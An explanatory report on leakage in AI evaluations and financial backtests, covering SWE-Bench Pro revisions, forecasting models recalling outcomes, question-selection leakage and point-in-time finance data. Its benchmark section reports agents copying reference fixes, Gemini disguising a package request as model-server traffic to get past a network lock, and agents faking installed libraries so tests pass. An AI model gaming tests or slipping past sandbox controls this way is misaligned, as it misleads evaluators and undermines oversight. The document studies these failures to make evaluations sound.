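Scale AI has since revised its benchmark with the model developer Reflection AI. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that, in an earlier round of checks, a leading model copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model still solved 237 of those tasks, or about two thirds. The other 114 are 15.6% of the full set of 731, a loss about as large as the one Cursor measured for Opus 4.8.

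*SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, a separate repair of the same benchmark, reported a larger effect. The repair blocks a list of code-hosting sites and hides test files. With the leaks blocked, 186 of one model's passes became failures, while 15 failures became passes. If the comparison covered all 731 tasks, the net loss of 171 would be about 23 percentage points. Some of the changes in both directions are probably due to chance, because an agent can get a different result when it repeats a task.

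The benchmark had other faults besides leaks. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated in July 2026 that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and it withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. Some hidden tests required details that the instructions never mentioned. In one task, the agent had to list the applications installed on a Mac. Two agents followed the instructions and reported an application as "Sample.app", but the hidden test checked for "Sample", because the original programmer's code removed ".app" from the name.

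Agents that did the work themselves failed this task, but an agent that copied the original fix would have passed. Sealing a benchmark that contains such tasks removes the false passes but not the false failures, so the sealed score can be too low. The revision addressed both problems. It corrected 391 tasks and dropped 89, leaving 642. Among 27 tasks with repaired instructions, 18 had been failed by every agent in the earlier tests, and all the leading systems now solve 15 of those 18.

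The new version also has what Dan and colleagues call a locked protocol. While the agent works, its machine can reach only the server that runs the model. The evaluators also switch off any web tools that run outside that machine and remove the fixing commits from the history. This is stricter than the seal CAIS describes, which blocks GitHub's addresses but leaves copies on other sites within reach. It also blocks the package registries that Cursor left open. In one run, Google's Gemini disguised a request for a software package as traffic to the model's server, and the lock blocked it.

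Blocking network access led to a different kind of false pass. Some agents that could not download a library faked one, for example by altering the machine's store of installed packages, and the tests then passed on that machine. To catch this, the evaluators copy only the agent's changes to the project into a fresh environment and run the tests there, so a repair that relies on a fake library fails.

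Scores under the locked protocol were very high. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks, Kimi K3 97.5%, GPT-6 Astra 96.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 94.9%. The lowest-scoring of the 11 systems, Claude Haiku 5.5, solved 87.2%. On a subset of 51 hard tasks, scores ranged from 52.9% to 98.0%.

Looking up fixes online can add little to the best scores on this benchmark. With the network open, Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs, but it could gain at most 0.6 points, compared with 12.8 for Haiku 5.5. Blocking the network doesn't stop a model from using fixes it remembers from training, and the fixes in this benchmark are older than the models, so the models may have seen them.

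### Whether looking up a fix is cheating

Programmers who defend the agents say that professionals search the web and read a project's history all the time. If somebody has already fixed a bug, finding that fix is quicker and often safer than writing a new one. In many of these tests, nobody told the agents to ignore existing fixes. On this view, a sealed harness creates an artificial situation by removing tools the agent would have at work.

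Sealing can also keep an agent from using legitimate information. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes tests in which the researchers banned web access because they judged leaks to be the greater risk, even though some issues contain links and images that the agent needs to understand the bug. They also banned inspection of the stored history, and where they couldn't block this, they marked any successful run that had used the history as a failure. That rule is too strict, because it also penalises agents that read only commits from before the as-of date.

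Looking up the fix makes a SWE-bench score misleading, because readers generally want to know how well an agent repairs bugs that nobody has repaired yet. Those bugs have no later commit to find, so an agent that passed by copying one has given no evidence that it could repair them. This is true even if the agent broke no rule and "cheating" may be an unfair word for what it did.

Jain accepts that some tests should measure how well agents use the material around a codebase, and objects only when access to it changes what the score means. That seems right, since a company might want an agent that notices when a newer version of a library already contains the fix. A benchmark could test for this, but it should also include bugs with no published fix and report the result separately from the ability to write fixes.

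The as-of date is a fairer boundary for a test of repair than a ban on looking things up. The original programmer had access to old documentation, earlier discussions and past commits, but not to the later fix. Evaluators can delete only the stored history from after that date, as Gupta and colleagues did. Cursor and CAIS instead hid the whole history, including the part an agent could fairly have used.

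Material published after the task is harder to block on the open web, because date filters let so much of it through. Cursor prefers tasks from private repositories because their fixes were never published, so agents can use the web freely. But outsiders can't inspect those tasks, and Cursor uses them to compare its own model with competitors' models.

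## Leaks that remain when the tools are sealed: model memory and the choice of questions

An evaluator can block every page and file from after the as-of date and still get an inflated score. The model may have learned the outcome in training, or the agent may be able to deduce it from the evaluator's choice of question. Filters on tools can't stop either leak, because the information doesn't come through the tools.

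### Why the stated training cutoff is not a safe bound

The obvious defence against memory is to test a model only on events after its training data ends. Most developers publish a training cutoff, but Paleka and colleagues warn against relying on it. Developers publish the cutoff to tell users when answers may be out of date, not to guarantee that the training data contains nothing newer. It may cover only the main body of training text and leave out newer material added in later stages of training. Some developers, such as Mistral, publish no cutoff.

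A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from August 2024 had an official knowledge cutoff of October 2023. When the researchers asked it when President Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it failed to identify any such meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November, which had become public only on 8 November. The researchers concede that this may have been a lucky guess, because in October the press had already discussed a possible meeting in November.

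The software around a model can also supply facts from after the model's cutoff. Anthropic's Claude app puts standing instructions, called a system prompt, before each conversation. At one point, this prompt reportedly included the fact that Donald Trump had been inaugurated in January 2025, although the model's stated cutoff was November 2024.

The release date is a safer bound. Developers rarely change a model's weights after release, and weights fixed by then can't encode later events. Paleka and colleagues make one exception for system prompts that the developer updates later. Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) also use the release date in *Fake Date Tests*, a Bank of Russia working paper, because they consider the term "cutoff" too vague.

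This rule leaves few events to test on, especially for the newest models. To compare several models on the same questions, an evaluator needs events that happened after the newest model's release.

### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

To get more questions, many evaluators use older events and tell the model to rely only on what was known by the as-of date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can do this. The researchers gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus tournaments and told them to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. About 200 of the questions had resolved before the earliest of the models' stated cutoffs, and 276 after the latest. If the models obeyed, they should have forecast the older events no better than the newer ones.

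Without the instruction, the models' Brier scores were much better on the older questions. The instruction closed 48% of that gap on average. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. The researchers suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events, such as elections, is harder for a model to suppress.

Asking the models to write out their reasoning did not close the gap, even though more than 98% of the written reasoning did not mention later events. An evaluator who looks for later facts in transcripts would therefore miss much of this leakage. The gap was larger for models that developers had specially trained to reason (0.097) than for the others (0.067).

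The newer questions might have been harder. To check, the researchers looked at forecasts that people on Metaculus had made in the first two weeks of each question. People scored 0.232 on the older set and 0.243 on the newer one, so the two were about equally difficult for them. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a model that really forecast as if it were 1 January 2023 would have to look further ahead for events in 2025 than for events in 2023, and could do worse for that reason alone.

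Comparing two models on the same questions avoids this problem. GPT-5.1 has a stated cutoff of September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2's is around the end of that year. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, where lower is better. On questions new to both, DeepSeek was slightly worse, at 0.23 against 0.21. Its advantage on the 2024 questions is therefore hard to explain except by memory.

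Eliseev and Seleznev found the same failure to follow a cutoff in economic forecasting, using a test that doesn't require the true outcome. They gave a model a few economic statistics, told it to ignore all information from after an early cutoff date, and asked for a forecast one year ahead. Then they repeated the request with the same statistics and cutoff, but gave "today" as a date well after the model's release. A model that used only the permitted information should give similar forecasts both times, but none of the models they tested did.

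### Training a model to respect a date

The wording of the instruction matters. In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) told models to answer as of a date before a disaster or other unpredictable event, and asked for the event's exact date. They counted only events that the model could date correctly when asked without restrictions. With the as-of date a week before the event, GPT-4o gave the true date 67% of the time when told only to suppose it was that day, and 38% when also told not to use later information. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the true date about 97% of the time with or without the extra instruction, but 20% of the time when asked to check and revise its own answer. No prompt worked reliably across the benchmark's four kinds of task.

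In *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to train models not to use facts from after a given date. They had GPT-5.4 read candidate answers alongside an as-of date, explain which facts came too late and give a verdict. They then trained two small Qwen models to write such critiques. At test time, the models answered questions without writing a critique first.

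On an extended version of the event-date test, the smaller Qwen model's leakage fell from 76.75% to 0.75%, and the larger one's from 69.8% to 5.8%. Far more capable models without this training leaked more often: Claude Opus 4.6 on 20.5% of the questions, GPT-5.4 on 22.25% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 42%. The improvement was smaller when the models had to write several facts about a topic as of a past year. The share of facts from after that year fell from 21.8% to 14.0% for the smaller Qwen model and from 23.3% to 11.8% for the larger.

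These results don't show that the training would make a backtest safe. The prompts allowed the models to answer "I don't know", and a model that always did so would have had no leakage on the event dates. A forecaster has to give a probability, and a remembered outcome can move that probability from 40% to 80% without the model stating any later fact. Ding and colleagues did not test for this, but Li and colleagues did, and they found leakage even where the reasoning looked free of it.

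### Look-Ahead-Bench

*Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) measured the effect of memory on simulated trading. Benhenda ran an open-source trading agent with different language models. Once a month, the agent divided its money among Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Nvidia and Tesla. He tested it over April to September 2021, which the ordinary models' training data could cover, and over July to December 2024, which he took to be after their training cutoffs. Buying and holding the five shares earned about 25% in each period. The table shows how many percentage points each strategy earned above or below that.

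| Strategy | 2021 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +13.8 | −3.4 | −17.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +19.3 | +4.0 | −15.3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
| Pitinf-Large | +6.0 | +7.3 | +1.3 |
| Buy recent winners | +8.0 | +5.8 | −2.2 |
| Buy recent losers | −4.6 | −15.4 | −10.8 |
| Random trades | −13.9 | −24.2 | −10.3 |
| Follow moving averages | −27.8 | −17.8 | +9.9 |

Pitinf-Large, a model sold for backtesting, has an effective cutoff of January 2020, so both periods were new to it. The ordinary models lost most or all of their advantage in the later period, as they would if that advantage had come from memorized share prices.

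The evidence is suggestive but thin. The simple rules in the last four rows have no memory, yet their results changed by −10.8 to +9.9 points. Changes of that size can evidently happen by chance with five shares and one six-month run per period. The training cutoffs are also uncertain. Benhenda gives July 2024 for DeepSeek 3.2, but Li and colleagues list December 2024 for an experimental version of it. If the later date is right, DeepSeek's training data covered most of the second period too, and something other than a lack of memory must explain its poor result. Benhenda calls the study a proof of concept and recommends at least 20 shares and four periods.

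### Models trained only on text up to a date

A more thorough solution is to train a model that has never seen the later text. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes ChronoGPT, a series of models with one for each year from 1999 to 2024. The first was trained on text published before 2000, and each later version was trained further on newer text. A researcher can backtest a decision from 2010 with a model whose training text ends in 2009.

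Developers make such a model follow instructions by training it further on example conversations, and modern examples can reintroduce later knowledge. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), the same researchers used GPT-4.1 to screen the examples and kept only those it labelled with full confidence as text that could have been written before 2000. They then tested the models by listing three successive US presidents and asking for the next. No model gave the right answer for an election after its cutoff. This result is reassuring, but it is weak evidence against leakage because the models also missed 16 of the 83 answers that their training data covered.

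*DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang et al., 2026) sorted its training text by the date a crawler copied each page. That date can be much later than the date of writing, but the copy can't contain anything added afterwards. Filtering by crawl date therefore excludes pages updated after the cutoff, which can get past a search engine's date filter.

These models are much less capable than ordinary ones. The instruction-tuned ChronoGPT models won 12.6% to 16.8% of head-to-head comparisons with a small Qwen model trained on about 31 times as much text. Kelly, Schwab and colleagues narrowed the gap in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) with a larger series of models covering 2013 to 2024. Their best model averaged 58.1% on seven tests of common sense and language understanding, compared with 48.9% for ChronoGPT and 69.2% for Gemma 3, an ordinary Google model of the same size. The 11-point gap to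 Gemma 3, which is itself a small model at that size, is too large to support their conclusion that avoiding look-ahead bias sacrifices very little ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge on which guessing scores 25%, the instruction-tuned models from both Kelly's and Yan's teams scored between 23% and 24%.

Models with early cutoffs also have very little text to train on. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) notes that most of the available historical text comes from scanned print, and that generating more with a modern model would bring back the knowledge the cutoff is meant to exclude. In *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, Talkie-1930, a model trained on old text, scored 22.6 for knowledge, compared with 94.4 for the modern Kimi K3.

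Dated models are still useful for measuring leakage. Yan and colleagues had their models classify each of 61,290 news headlines as good or bad for a company's share price. They simulated buying shares with good news and betting against shares with bad news, then calculated the Sharpe ratio (the mean return above the risk-free rate, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return). The ratio was 3.20 when each headline went to a model whose data ended the year before, and 3.65 when every headline went to the 2024 model. The increase is modest, perhaps because a small model can't memorize how thousands of shares moved on particular days. The effect could be larger with larger models and more famous events.

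Dated models have a more basic limitation for evaluating agents. An evaluator usually wants to know how good a particular agent is, and replacing its model with a dated one means testing a different agent.

### When the choice of question gives away the answer

A model with no memory of the outcome can still benefit from how an evaluator selects questions. Paleka and colleagues call this logical leakage. Their question about Queen Elizabeth, which could only have resolved as "no" by 2025, is an example. They compare this kind of leakage to a time traveller from 2035 who asks you whether humanity will find alien life before 2040. Someone from 2035 can know the answer only if it is yes.

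The same problem affects any question whose deadline has not passed. Suppose an evaluator collects questions about whether events will happen before 2036 and keeps only those that have already resolved. Every answer is yes, because nobody can confirm a "no" until 2036. A forecaster who notices this can answer 100% each time and get a perfect Brier score of 0. One who gives each event a 30% chance gets a worse score, (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49, even if 30% was a sensible estimate.

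Paleka and colleagues looked for such questions in published datasets. In a set that Halawi and colleagues released in 2024, at least 3.8% of the questions had resolved early in this way. One question that could have resolved early was whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. In PROPHET, a forecasting benchmark from 2025, the share was at least 10%. If 10% of a benchmark consisted of questions like those in the example, and both forecasters scored 0.20 on the rest, the one using the shortcut would score 0.18 overall and the other 0.229. At 3.8%, the difference would be about 0.02. Paleka and colleagues did not show that any model had used the shortcut. To deduce it, a model would have to recognize or guess that it is being backtested, but a model trained on similar questions could learn the pattern without deducing it.

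### Questions written from later news

Questions written after the event can also reveal their answers. To get more questions than forecasting websites provide, some researchers have a language model write them from news articles, supposedly as somebody could have asked them earlier. But news articles mostly report things that happened. One such dataset asks whether a body would turn up in a trash can on one block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked this beforehand, and a sensible forecaster would put the chance near zero, but a forecaster who realises that the question came from a news story would correctly answer yes. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the questions in that dataset are this specific, though they call the judgement subjective.

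To test how well the wording alone predicts the answer, they trained a small language model from 2021 on earlier questions and tested it on later ones, without any articles. The model was too old to know the outcomes and probably too weak to forecast them. Yet it chose the right answer up to 80% of the time on four-option questions from the same dataset, where guessing would give 25%. When the researchers generated new questions with a newer model and better prompts, it still got 55%. On yes-or-no questions that people wrote on Metaculus and another forecasting site, Manifold, it got 55% and 59%, not far above the 50% from guessing.

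Some researchers add altered versions of each question that resolve the opposite way, so that "yes" is no longer the safe answer. This balances the answers but leaves the questions just as oddly specific. It also can't supply the questions that nobody thought to write. After a company closes, for example, reporters stop covering it, so articles rarely lead to questions about its later revenue. This gap resembles survivorship bias in finance, where failed companies are missing from the data.

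### Keeping only questions that could have gone either way

To avoid logical leakage, Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping only questions for which every possible outcome could be checked by the time of the test. The evaluator should therefore select questions by their deadline rather than by whether they have resolved. The question about Queen Elizabeth failed this rule in 2025 but has passed it since April 2026, when she would have turned 100. The question about Sudan fails it until 2036, even if a civil war has already resolved the question.

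Dropping questions because the model might remember their answers can itself leak information. Suppose a model came out in June 2026, and a question from January asked whether a minister would resign by September. Dropping every such question that was settled before June removes all the early resignations, so the remaining answers lean towards no. If the as-of date is still January, the selection leaks the fact that the minister was still in office in June. Moving the as-of date to the model's release or later solves this, because that fact was public by then.

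Together, these rules limit how far ahead the forecasts in a backtest can reach. A model released six months ago can only be tested on forecasts of six months or less, and a good score on those may be weak evidence of how well it forecasts the next five years.

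## How finance keeps later data out of a backtest

Many of the figures investors use come out weeks after the period they describe, and some are revised months later. A backtest therefore has to use the information that was available on each simulated day, including figures that later turned out to be wrong.

### Data with two dates

A point-in-time database records both the period each value describes and the day the value became known. When a company corrects a figure, the database adds a new row and keeps the old one. To simulate a decision on a given day, the backtest uses the latest value for each period that was known by that day.

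Suppose a company announces on 5 May that it earned $1.20 a share in the quarter ending 31 March. On 12 November it restates the figure as $0.80, because it had counted some sales too early. The careless backtest in the table uses an ordinary database with one row per quarter, where the restated figure has replaced the original.

| Simulated date | Correct backtest | Careless backtest |
|---|---|---|
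| 1 April | No figure for this quarter yet | $0.80 |
| 1 June | $1.20 | $0.80 |
| 1 December | $0.80 | $0.80 |

On 1 April, the careless backtest has the quarter's earnings almost five weeks before the company announced any. On 1 June, it has a figure that nobody outside the company would see until November. In that backtest, a strategy that avoids companies with weak earnings would not hold this share over the summer, and so would avoid any fall in its price after the restatement. The two backtests agree on 1 December, but only the correct one shows that the company restated its earnings, which an investor might treat as a warning.

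The time of day can matter too. If the company made its announcement after the market closed on 5 May, a simulated trader should not act on it until 6 May.

### When the database has no publication dates

Many databases record the period a figure describes but not the date it was published, so researchers assume a delay. In a widely copied convention from 1992, Eugene Fama and Kenneth French matched accounts for financial years ending in one calendar year with share returns from July of the next year. This gives a company six months to publish its accounts if its financial year ends in December, and 17 months if it ends in January.

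An assumed delay can be too long or too short. In the example above, a three-month delay would hide the earnings until the end of June, although investors had known them since 5 May. If another company took four months to report, the same delay would let the backtest use its figures a month before they were published.

A delay also doesn't prevent leakage from restated figures. From July, the backtest would use $0.80 while investors still believed the figure was $1.20. Paleka and colleagues mention the energy company Enron, which drastically restated its earnings for 1998 to 2001. Many data repositories no longer report the original figures, so a strategy tested on their data could avoid Enron because of information that investors did not have at the time.

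Point-in-time company databases, such as S&P's Compustat Snapshot, deal with both problems by storing each figure as the company first reported it, along with any later changes. Their histories can be shorter than those of ordinary databases, because a vendor that overwrote its old figures may be unable to recover them.

### Vintages of economic statistics

Governments revise economic statistics as more information comes in. Economists call the data available on a particular date a vintage. A collection of vintages preserves earlier versions of statistics, roughly as a frozen corpus preserves earlier versions of web pages.

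The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis keeps such a collection, called ALFRED, alongside FRED, its database of current figures. FRED's documentation gives the example of US unemployment in January 1990. The government reported a rate of 5.3% on 2 February 1990 and revised it to 5.4% on 8 March 1996. Some revisions are much larger. The FRED Blog's *What can ALFRED do for you?* gives the jobs figures for September 2017, when two hurricanes had just hit the United States. The first report showed a loss of 33,000 jobs, and the next two showed gains of as many as 38,000. A backtest that uses a later figure leaves out the job loss that was reported to investors at the time.

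Users can easily get the wrong vintage by accident. FRED and ALFRED share web addresses for automated requests, and according to FRED, these return the values as they stand today unless the user sets another date. The search tools that Xian and colleagues studied had the same kind of default.

Rebuilding old vintages takes a lot of work. *A real-time data set for macroeconomists* (Croushore and Stark, 2001) describes collecting US statistics as they stood in the middle of each quarter since November 1965. The work had already taken eight years, and students did much of the typing. Old publications contained the revised numbers but not always their release dates, so the researchers had to work out which figures were available on each date. The collection is now the Philadelphia Fed's *Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists*, which the bank updates every month.

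Croushore and Stark found large revisions even to averages over several years. Average annual growth in US business investment between late 1989 and late 1994 was 5.7% in the 1995 vintage but only 2.7% in the 1999 vintage, mostly because the government had changed its method of adjusting for price changes.

Yet the revisions hardly affected the forecasting test, which used a simple model to predict the next year's growth in national output from recent growth, in every quarter from late 1965. The typical error was 2.38 percentage points with the data available at the time and 2.40 with revised data. The difference may have been small because the model's errors were large compared with the revisions. Within some five-year periods, the gap was wider, at around 0.2 points.

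Even so, Stark and Croushore (2002) warn in *Forecasting with a Real-time Data Set for Macroeconomists* that forecast errors can look deceptively low when researchers use the latest revised data. Their earlier paper cites a study by Diebold and Rudebusch of an index meant to give early signs of changes in the economy. The index predicted industrial production much less well in real time than its revised version did.

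The choice of vintage to score the forecasts against made a bigger difference. The forecasts based on real-time data had an error of 2.38 when Croushore and Stark compared them with growth as reported in 1999. The error was 2.67 against the figures published a year after each forecast period, and 2.80 against the last figures before the next major revision. Anyone who asks an agent to forecast an economic statistic should therefore specify in advance which release they will use to score the forecast.

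### A database that changed between downloads

Publication dates don't keep later data out of a backtest if a vendor changes old records without leaving a trace. *Rewriting History* (Ljungqvist, Malloy and Marston, 2009) found such changes in I/B/E/S, a database of analysts' recommendations to buy, hold or sell shares, by comparing seven copies downloaded between 2000 and 2007. From one copy to the next, between 1.6% and 21.7% of the records for the same past period had changed. The largest change was between the 2004 and 2005 copies, when 92,244 of 450,225 records disappeared.

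Many of the changes came from a clerical error. Brokers use different words for their ratings, so the vendor, Thomson Financial, kept a table that converted each broker's ratings to a five-point scale. When a broker changed its wording, a clerk sometimes overwrote the old entry, and the next export dropped every past recommendation that used the old words. In September 2001, the database lost all 1,716 of one broker's past "market perform" ratings this way. Thomson restored them in November 2002.

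Other changes put later information into old records. When brokers adopted a new rating scale, some asked Thomson to convert their past recommendations to it. A converted record could keep its original date but show a rating that investors had never seen, so a filter on that date would not exclude it.

Ljungqvist and colleagues ran the same backtests on different copies, using a corrected version of the 2007 copy as the standard. The errors pushed results in both directions:

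- In the 2004 copy, shares that analysts had upgraded rose by 2.30% over the three days around the upgrade. The corrected figure was 3.02%, so the old copy understated the effect.
- A strategy based on changes in analysts' average rating looked 7% to 8% more profitable before 2001 in the 2003, 2004 and 2005 copies than in the corrected one.
- The 2002 copy overstated by about a fifth how far analysts who had picked shares well continued to do so.

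The researchers checked only three findings in the literature, and all three generally kept the same direction. They advise against reusing old downloads because newer ones contain the corrections. A researcher who wants others to reproduce a result should still keep the exact copy used.

Recorded share returns can also change later. The standard source for US shares is CRSP, the Center for Research in Security Prices. *Rewriting CRSP History* (2026) examines changes to CRSP's past monthly returns and finds that 34% of articles published in five leading finance journals over the last 25 years included an analysis based on CRSP returns. It is unclear how much the changes affect those results.

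### Dead funds and delisted companies

A backtest can also go wrong when funds that closed are missing from the data. If a researcher starts with today's list of funds and looks up their past returns, the sample includes only funds that survived, and nobody could have chosen from that list at the time. To avoid this survivorship bias, a researcher has to start with the funds that existed on the simulated date and follow all of them, including those that later closed.

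Elton, Gruber and Blake (1996), in *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, followed American mutual funds that existed at the end of 1976, including those that later merged into other funds. For merged funds, they used the merger terms to calculate what investors received. Carhart (1997), in *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, reports their estimate of survivorship bias as between zero and two percentage points a year, depending on the performance measure.

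The published version of Carhart's paper, written with Carpenter and other colleagues, covers 2,071 American share funds from 1962 to 1995. By the end, 725 of them had disappeared, having trailed the survivors by about 4% a year. Leaving them out raised average annual performance by only 0.07 percentage points in one-year samples, but by about one point in samples longer than 15 years.

The bias grows with the length of the sample because funds tend to close after several poor years rather than one. Suppose a fund closes whenever its total return over the past three years is too low. In a long sample, a survivor's return in most years counted towards three of these tests, all of which the fund passed, compared with only one test in a one-year sample.

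A complete database doesn't prevent survivorship bias if the test itself requires funds to survive. For example, a researcher studying whether good funds keep performing well might include only funds with three more years of returns. That rule uses later information to choose the sample. Carhart and colleagues point out that such studies can't avoid some of this bias, since a fund needs some later returns to be measured at all.

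Leaving out funds that have closed can make performance look either more or less persistent than it is. Brown and colleagues (1992) showed in *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies* that it can make past success appear to predict future success when it doesn't. Risky funds that do badly close, so the risky funds that remain are those that did well, and they raise the later results of past winners. In the data Carhart and colleagues studied, leaving out dead funds instead weakened the evidence that performance lasts. One reason could be that funds with repeated losses had disappeared, leaving a larger share of funds that recovered after a bad spell.

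The most important number missing from a company's data is often its final return. When an exchange delists a company, removing its shares from trading, investors may lose much of their money. In *The Delisting Bias in CRSP Data*, Shumway (1997) found that the CRSP stock database lacked correct final returns for most shares delisted since 1962 for bankruptcy or other negative reasons. He used prices from trading outside the exchanges to show that the missing losses were large.

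Even one missing loss can distort an average. Suppose 99 of 100 small companies return 1% in a month and the other is delisted with no recorded return. A researcher who drops that company gets an average of 1%, but if its shareholders lost 55%, the true average is 0.44%.

The 55% figure comes from *The Delisting Bias in CRSP's Nasdaq Data* (Shumway and Warther, 1999), which estimated that assigning this loss to companies delisted for poor performance would correct the bias on Nasdaq. Earlier research had found that shares in small companies on Nasdaq earned more than shares in large ones. After the correction, the paper found no evidence that this effect had ever existed. Researchers still need such corrections, and the SAFE Research Datacenter (2025) applies Shumway's procedure to CRSP data when delisting returns are missing.

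### Purging and embargo

Some strategies use a model that learns from past data, so researchers also have to keep the training data separate from the test data. A common method is cross-validation, in which the researcher divides the history into blocks, trains the model on all but one, tests it on the block left out, and repeats until every block has served as the test.

Training and test blocks can overlap even if they share no dates, because an outcome often takes time to unfold. If the model predicts each share's return over the next 20 trading days, a training example from the day before the test block has an outcome that falls almost entirely inside that block. The model therefore learns about price movements that the researcher will test it on.

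Marcos López de Prado, an investment researcher, describes two remedies in his book *Advances in Financial Machine Learning* (2018). Purging removes every training example whose outcome period overlaps that of a test example. An embargo also removes training examples from just after the test period, because markets change gradually and those days can still closely resemble it. He suggests that an embargo of about 1% of the observations is often enough.

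With 1,000 days of data and a test block from day 401 to day 600, the steps are as follows:

1. Remove days 381 to 400 from the training data, because their 20-day outcomes run into the test block.
2. Remove days 601 to 620, because the outcomes of the last test examples run up to day 620.
3. Apply a 10-day embargo and remove days 621 to 630.

This leaves 750 of the 800 training days. Longer outcome periods remove more days, so a model that predicts returns a year ahead would lose far more.

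Even after purging, cross-validation can train a model on data from after the test. In this example, the model trains on days 631 to 1,000, so it may learn how markets behaved in a later crisis and apply this to an earlier one. To simulate what a trader could have earned, a researcher has to train only on earlier days, and then needs only the first of the three steps.

### The F-Squared case

A backtest can use accurate prices and still apply them too early. This happened at F-Squared Investments, an American investment firm whose AlphaSector strategy moved money in and out of nine exchange-traded funds, each covering one industry. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment advisers, sets out the facts in its order *In the Matter of F-Squared Investments, Inc* (2014).

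The firm advertised a record going back to April 2001. For most of that period, the signals came from each fund's average price over the past 61 or 41 weeks. If the average had risen since the previous week, the signal was to hold the fund, and otherwise to stay out.

F-Squared's calculation applied each signal one week early. As in the example of the 20-day average, it therefore recorded purchases before the price rises that had triggered them, and sales before the falls that had triggered them.

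Over seven years, the false gains added up. The SEC calculated what $100,000 invested on 1 April 2001 would have been worth on 24 August 2008:

| Investment | Final value |
|---|---|
| S&P 500, an index of large US companies | $128,000 |
| AlphaSector with signals applied on time | $138,000 |
| AlphaSector as advertised | $235,000 |

The timing error accounted for $97,000 of AlphaSector's advertised $107,000 lead over the index. The SEC (2014) said in its press release that the error inflated the results by about 350%. That figure matches the ratio of the advertised gain ($135,000) to the gain without the error ($38,000), but the increase was about 255%.

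According to the order, the employee who had built the record noticed the error by late September 2008 and told the chief executive, but the firm kept advertising the record until September 2013. It also described the record as "not backtested", although no client had used the strategy during the years the record covered. By June 2014, about $28.5 billion tracked AlphaSector indexes. F-Squared admitted wrongdoing and paid $35 million. The SEC also brought a case against Virtus, which had used the record to attract investors without checking F-Squared's claims.

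Point-in-time prices would not have prevented this, because the prices were right and the mistake was in how the calculation used them. The order mentions an email about how the signals were dated. A date beside a signal could mean the week whose prices produced it or the week to trade on it, and the person running the backtest has to know which.

Researchers can expose such errors by delaying every signal by one period and rerunning the backtest. A strategy based on 41 weeks of prices should not depend heavily on a single week, but a one-week delay would have removed nearly three quarters of AlphaSector's advertised gain. A large drop is a good reason to inspect the dates, though it doesn't prove there is an error, since some real opportunities vanish within days.

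### What the controls cost and what they miss

These controls take time and reduce the amount of usable data. Delays exclude figures that investors already had, and purging discards training examples. Some records cannot be recovered. Carhart and colleagues searched magazines, newspapers and old reports for the returns of dead funds but found none for 53 of them, often because the funds had been too small to appear in any published source.

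The most serious gap is that researchers know how history went. Someone who designs a strategy in 2026 and tests it on 2005 to 2009 knows that banks collapsed in 2008. She might include a rule to sell bank shares when mortgage defaults rise, and never think of testing a similar rule for airlines and fuel prices. All the data the strategy uses could have been public on the simulated date, but she chose the rule because of what happened later. Fonseca's test for look-ahead would not catch this, because it checks whether later data change a given strategy's decisions, not how the strategy was chosen.

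AlphaSector had this problem as well as the timing error. F-Squared settled its rules in 2008, after testing several ways of turning the signals into a portfolio on data from the same seven years it later advertised. The person who wrote the algorithm behind the latest signals was 14 in 2001, when that period began. Even the correctly timed $138,000 is therefore weak evidence of what an investor could have earned with rules chosen in advance.

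Setting aside some years for a final test doesn't fully solve this, because the researcher remembers those years too. She can't forget them at will, and neither could the language models in Li and colleagues' experiment. Statistical corrections for the number of strategies tried can account for the rules she tested, but not for rules she skipped because she already knew they would have failed.

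## Rebuilding the web as it stood on a past date

An economist can use ALFRED to look up the unemployment rate as it was known on a given day. Giving an agent the same kind of access to the web is harder, because the evaluator has to recover both what each page contained on the as-of date and which pages a search would have returned that day. The rule from finance still applies, so an item belongs in the test if it was available by the as-of date, regardless of its content or stated date.

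### Filtering today's web or recording it at the time

Tao and colleagues express the choice in two equations. The first is the date filter described earlier, which gives the agent

{d in S(Q, W_T) : date(d) ≤ t},

where Q stands for the queries, W_T for the web on the day of the test, and t for the as-of date. The second describes their benchmark, ForecastGym, which gives the agent

S(Qₜ, Wₜ),

which are the results of queries sent at t to the web as it stood at t.

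Everything in the recorded set was public at t, because a search engine can't return a page that doesn't exist yet. The evaluator can ignore the dates on the pages, which are often wrong or missing, and use the time of the search. That time may be later than necessary, since an article published on 3 September and first retrieved on 14 September counts as known only from the 14th. But the article can never enter the test too early, as financial data can when the assumed reporting delay is too short.

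Both formulas use S for the search service, although the service changes between t and T. A recording keeps the order in which the service ranked the pages at t, so it also prevents ranking leakage. Filtering out later pages doesn't restore that order.

The drawback is that nobody can record a date that has already passed.

### Stored pages in today's order

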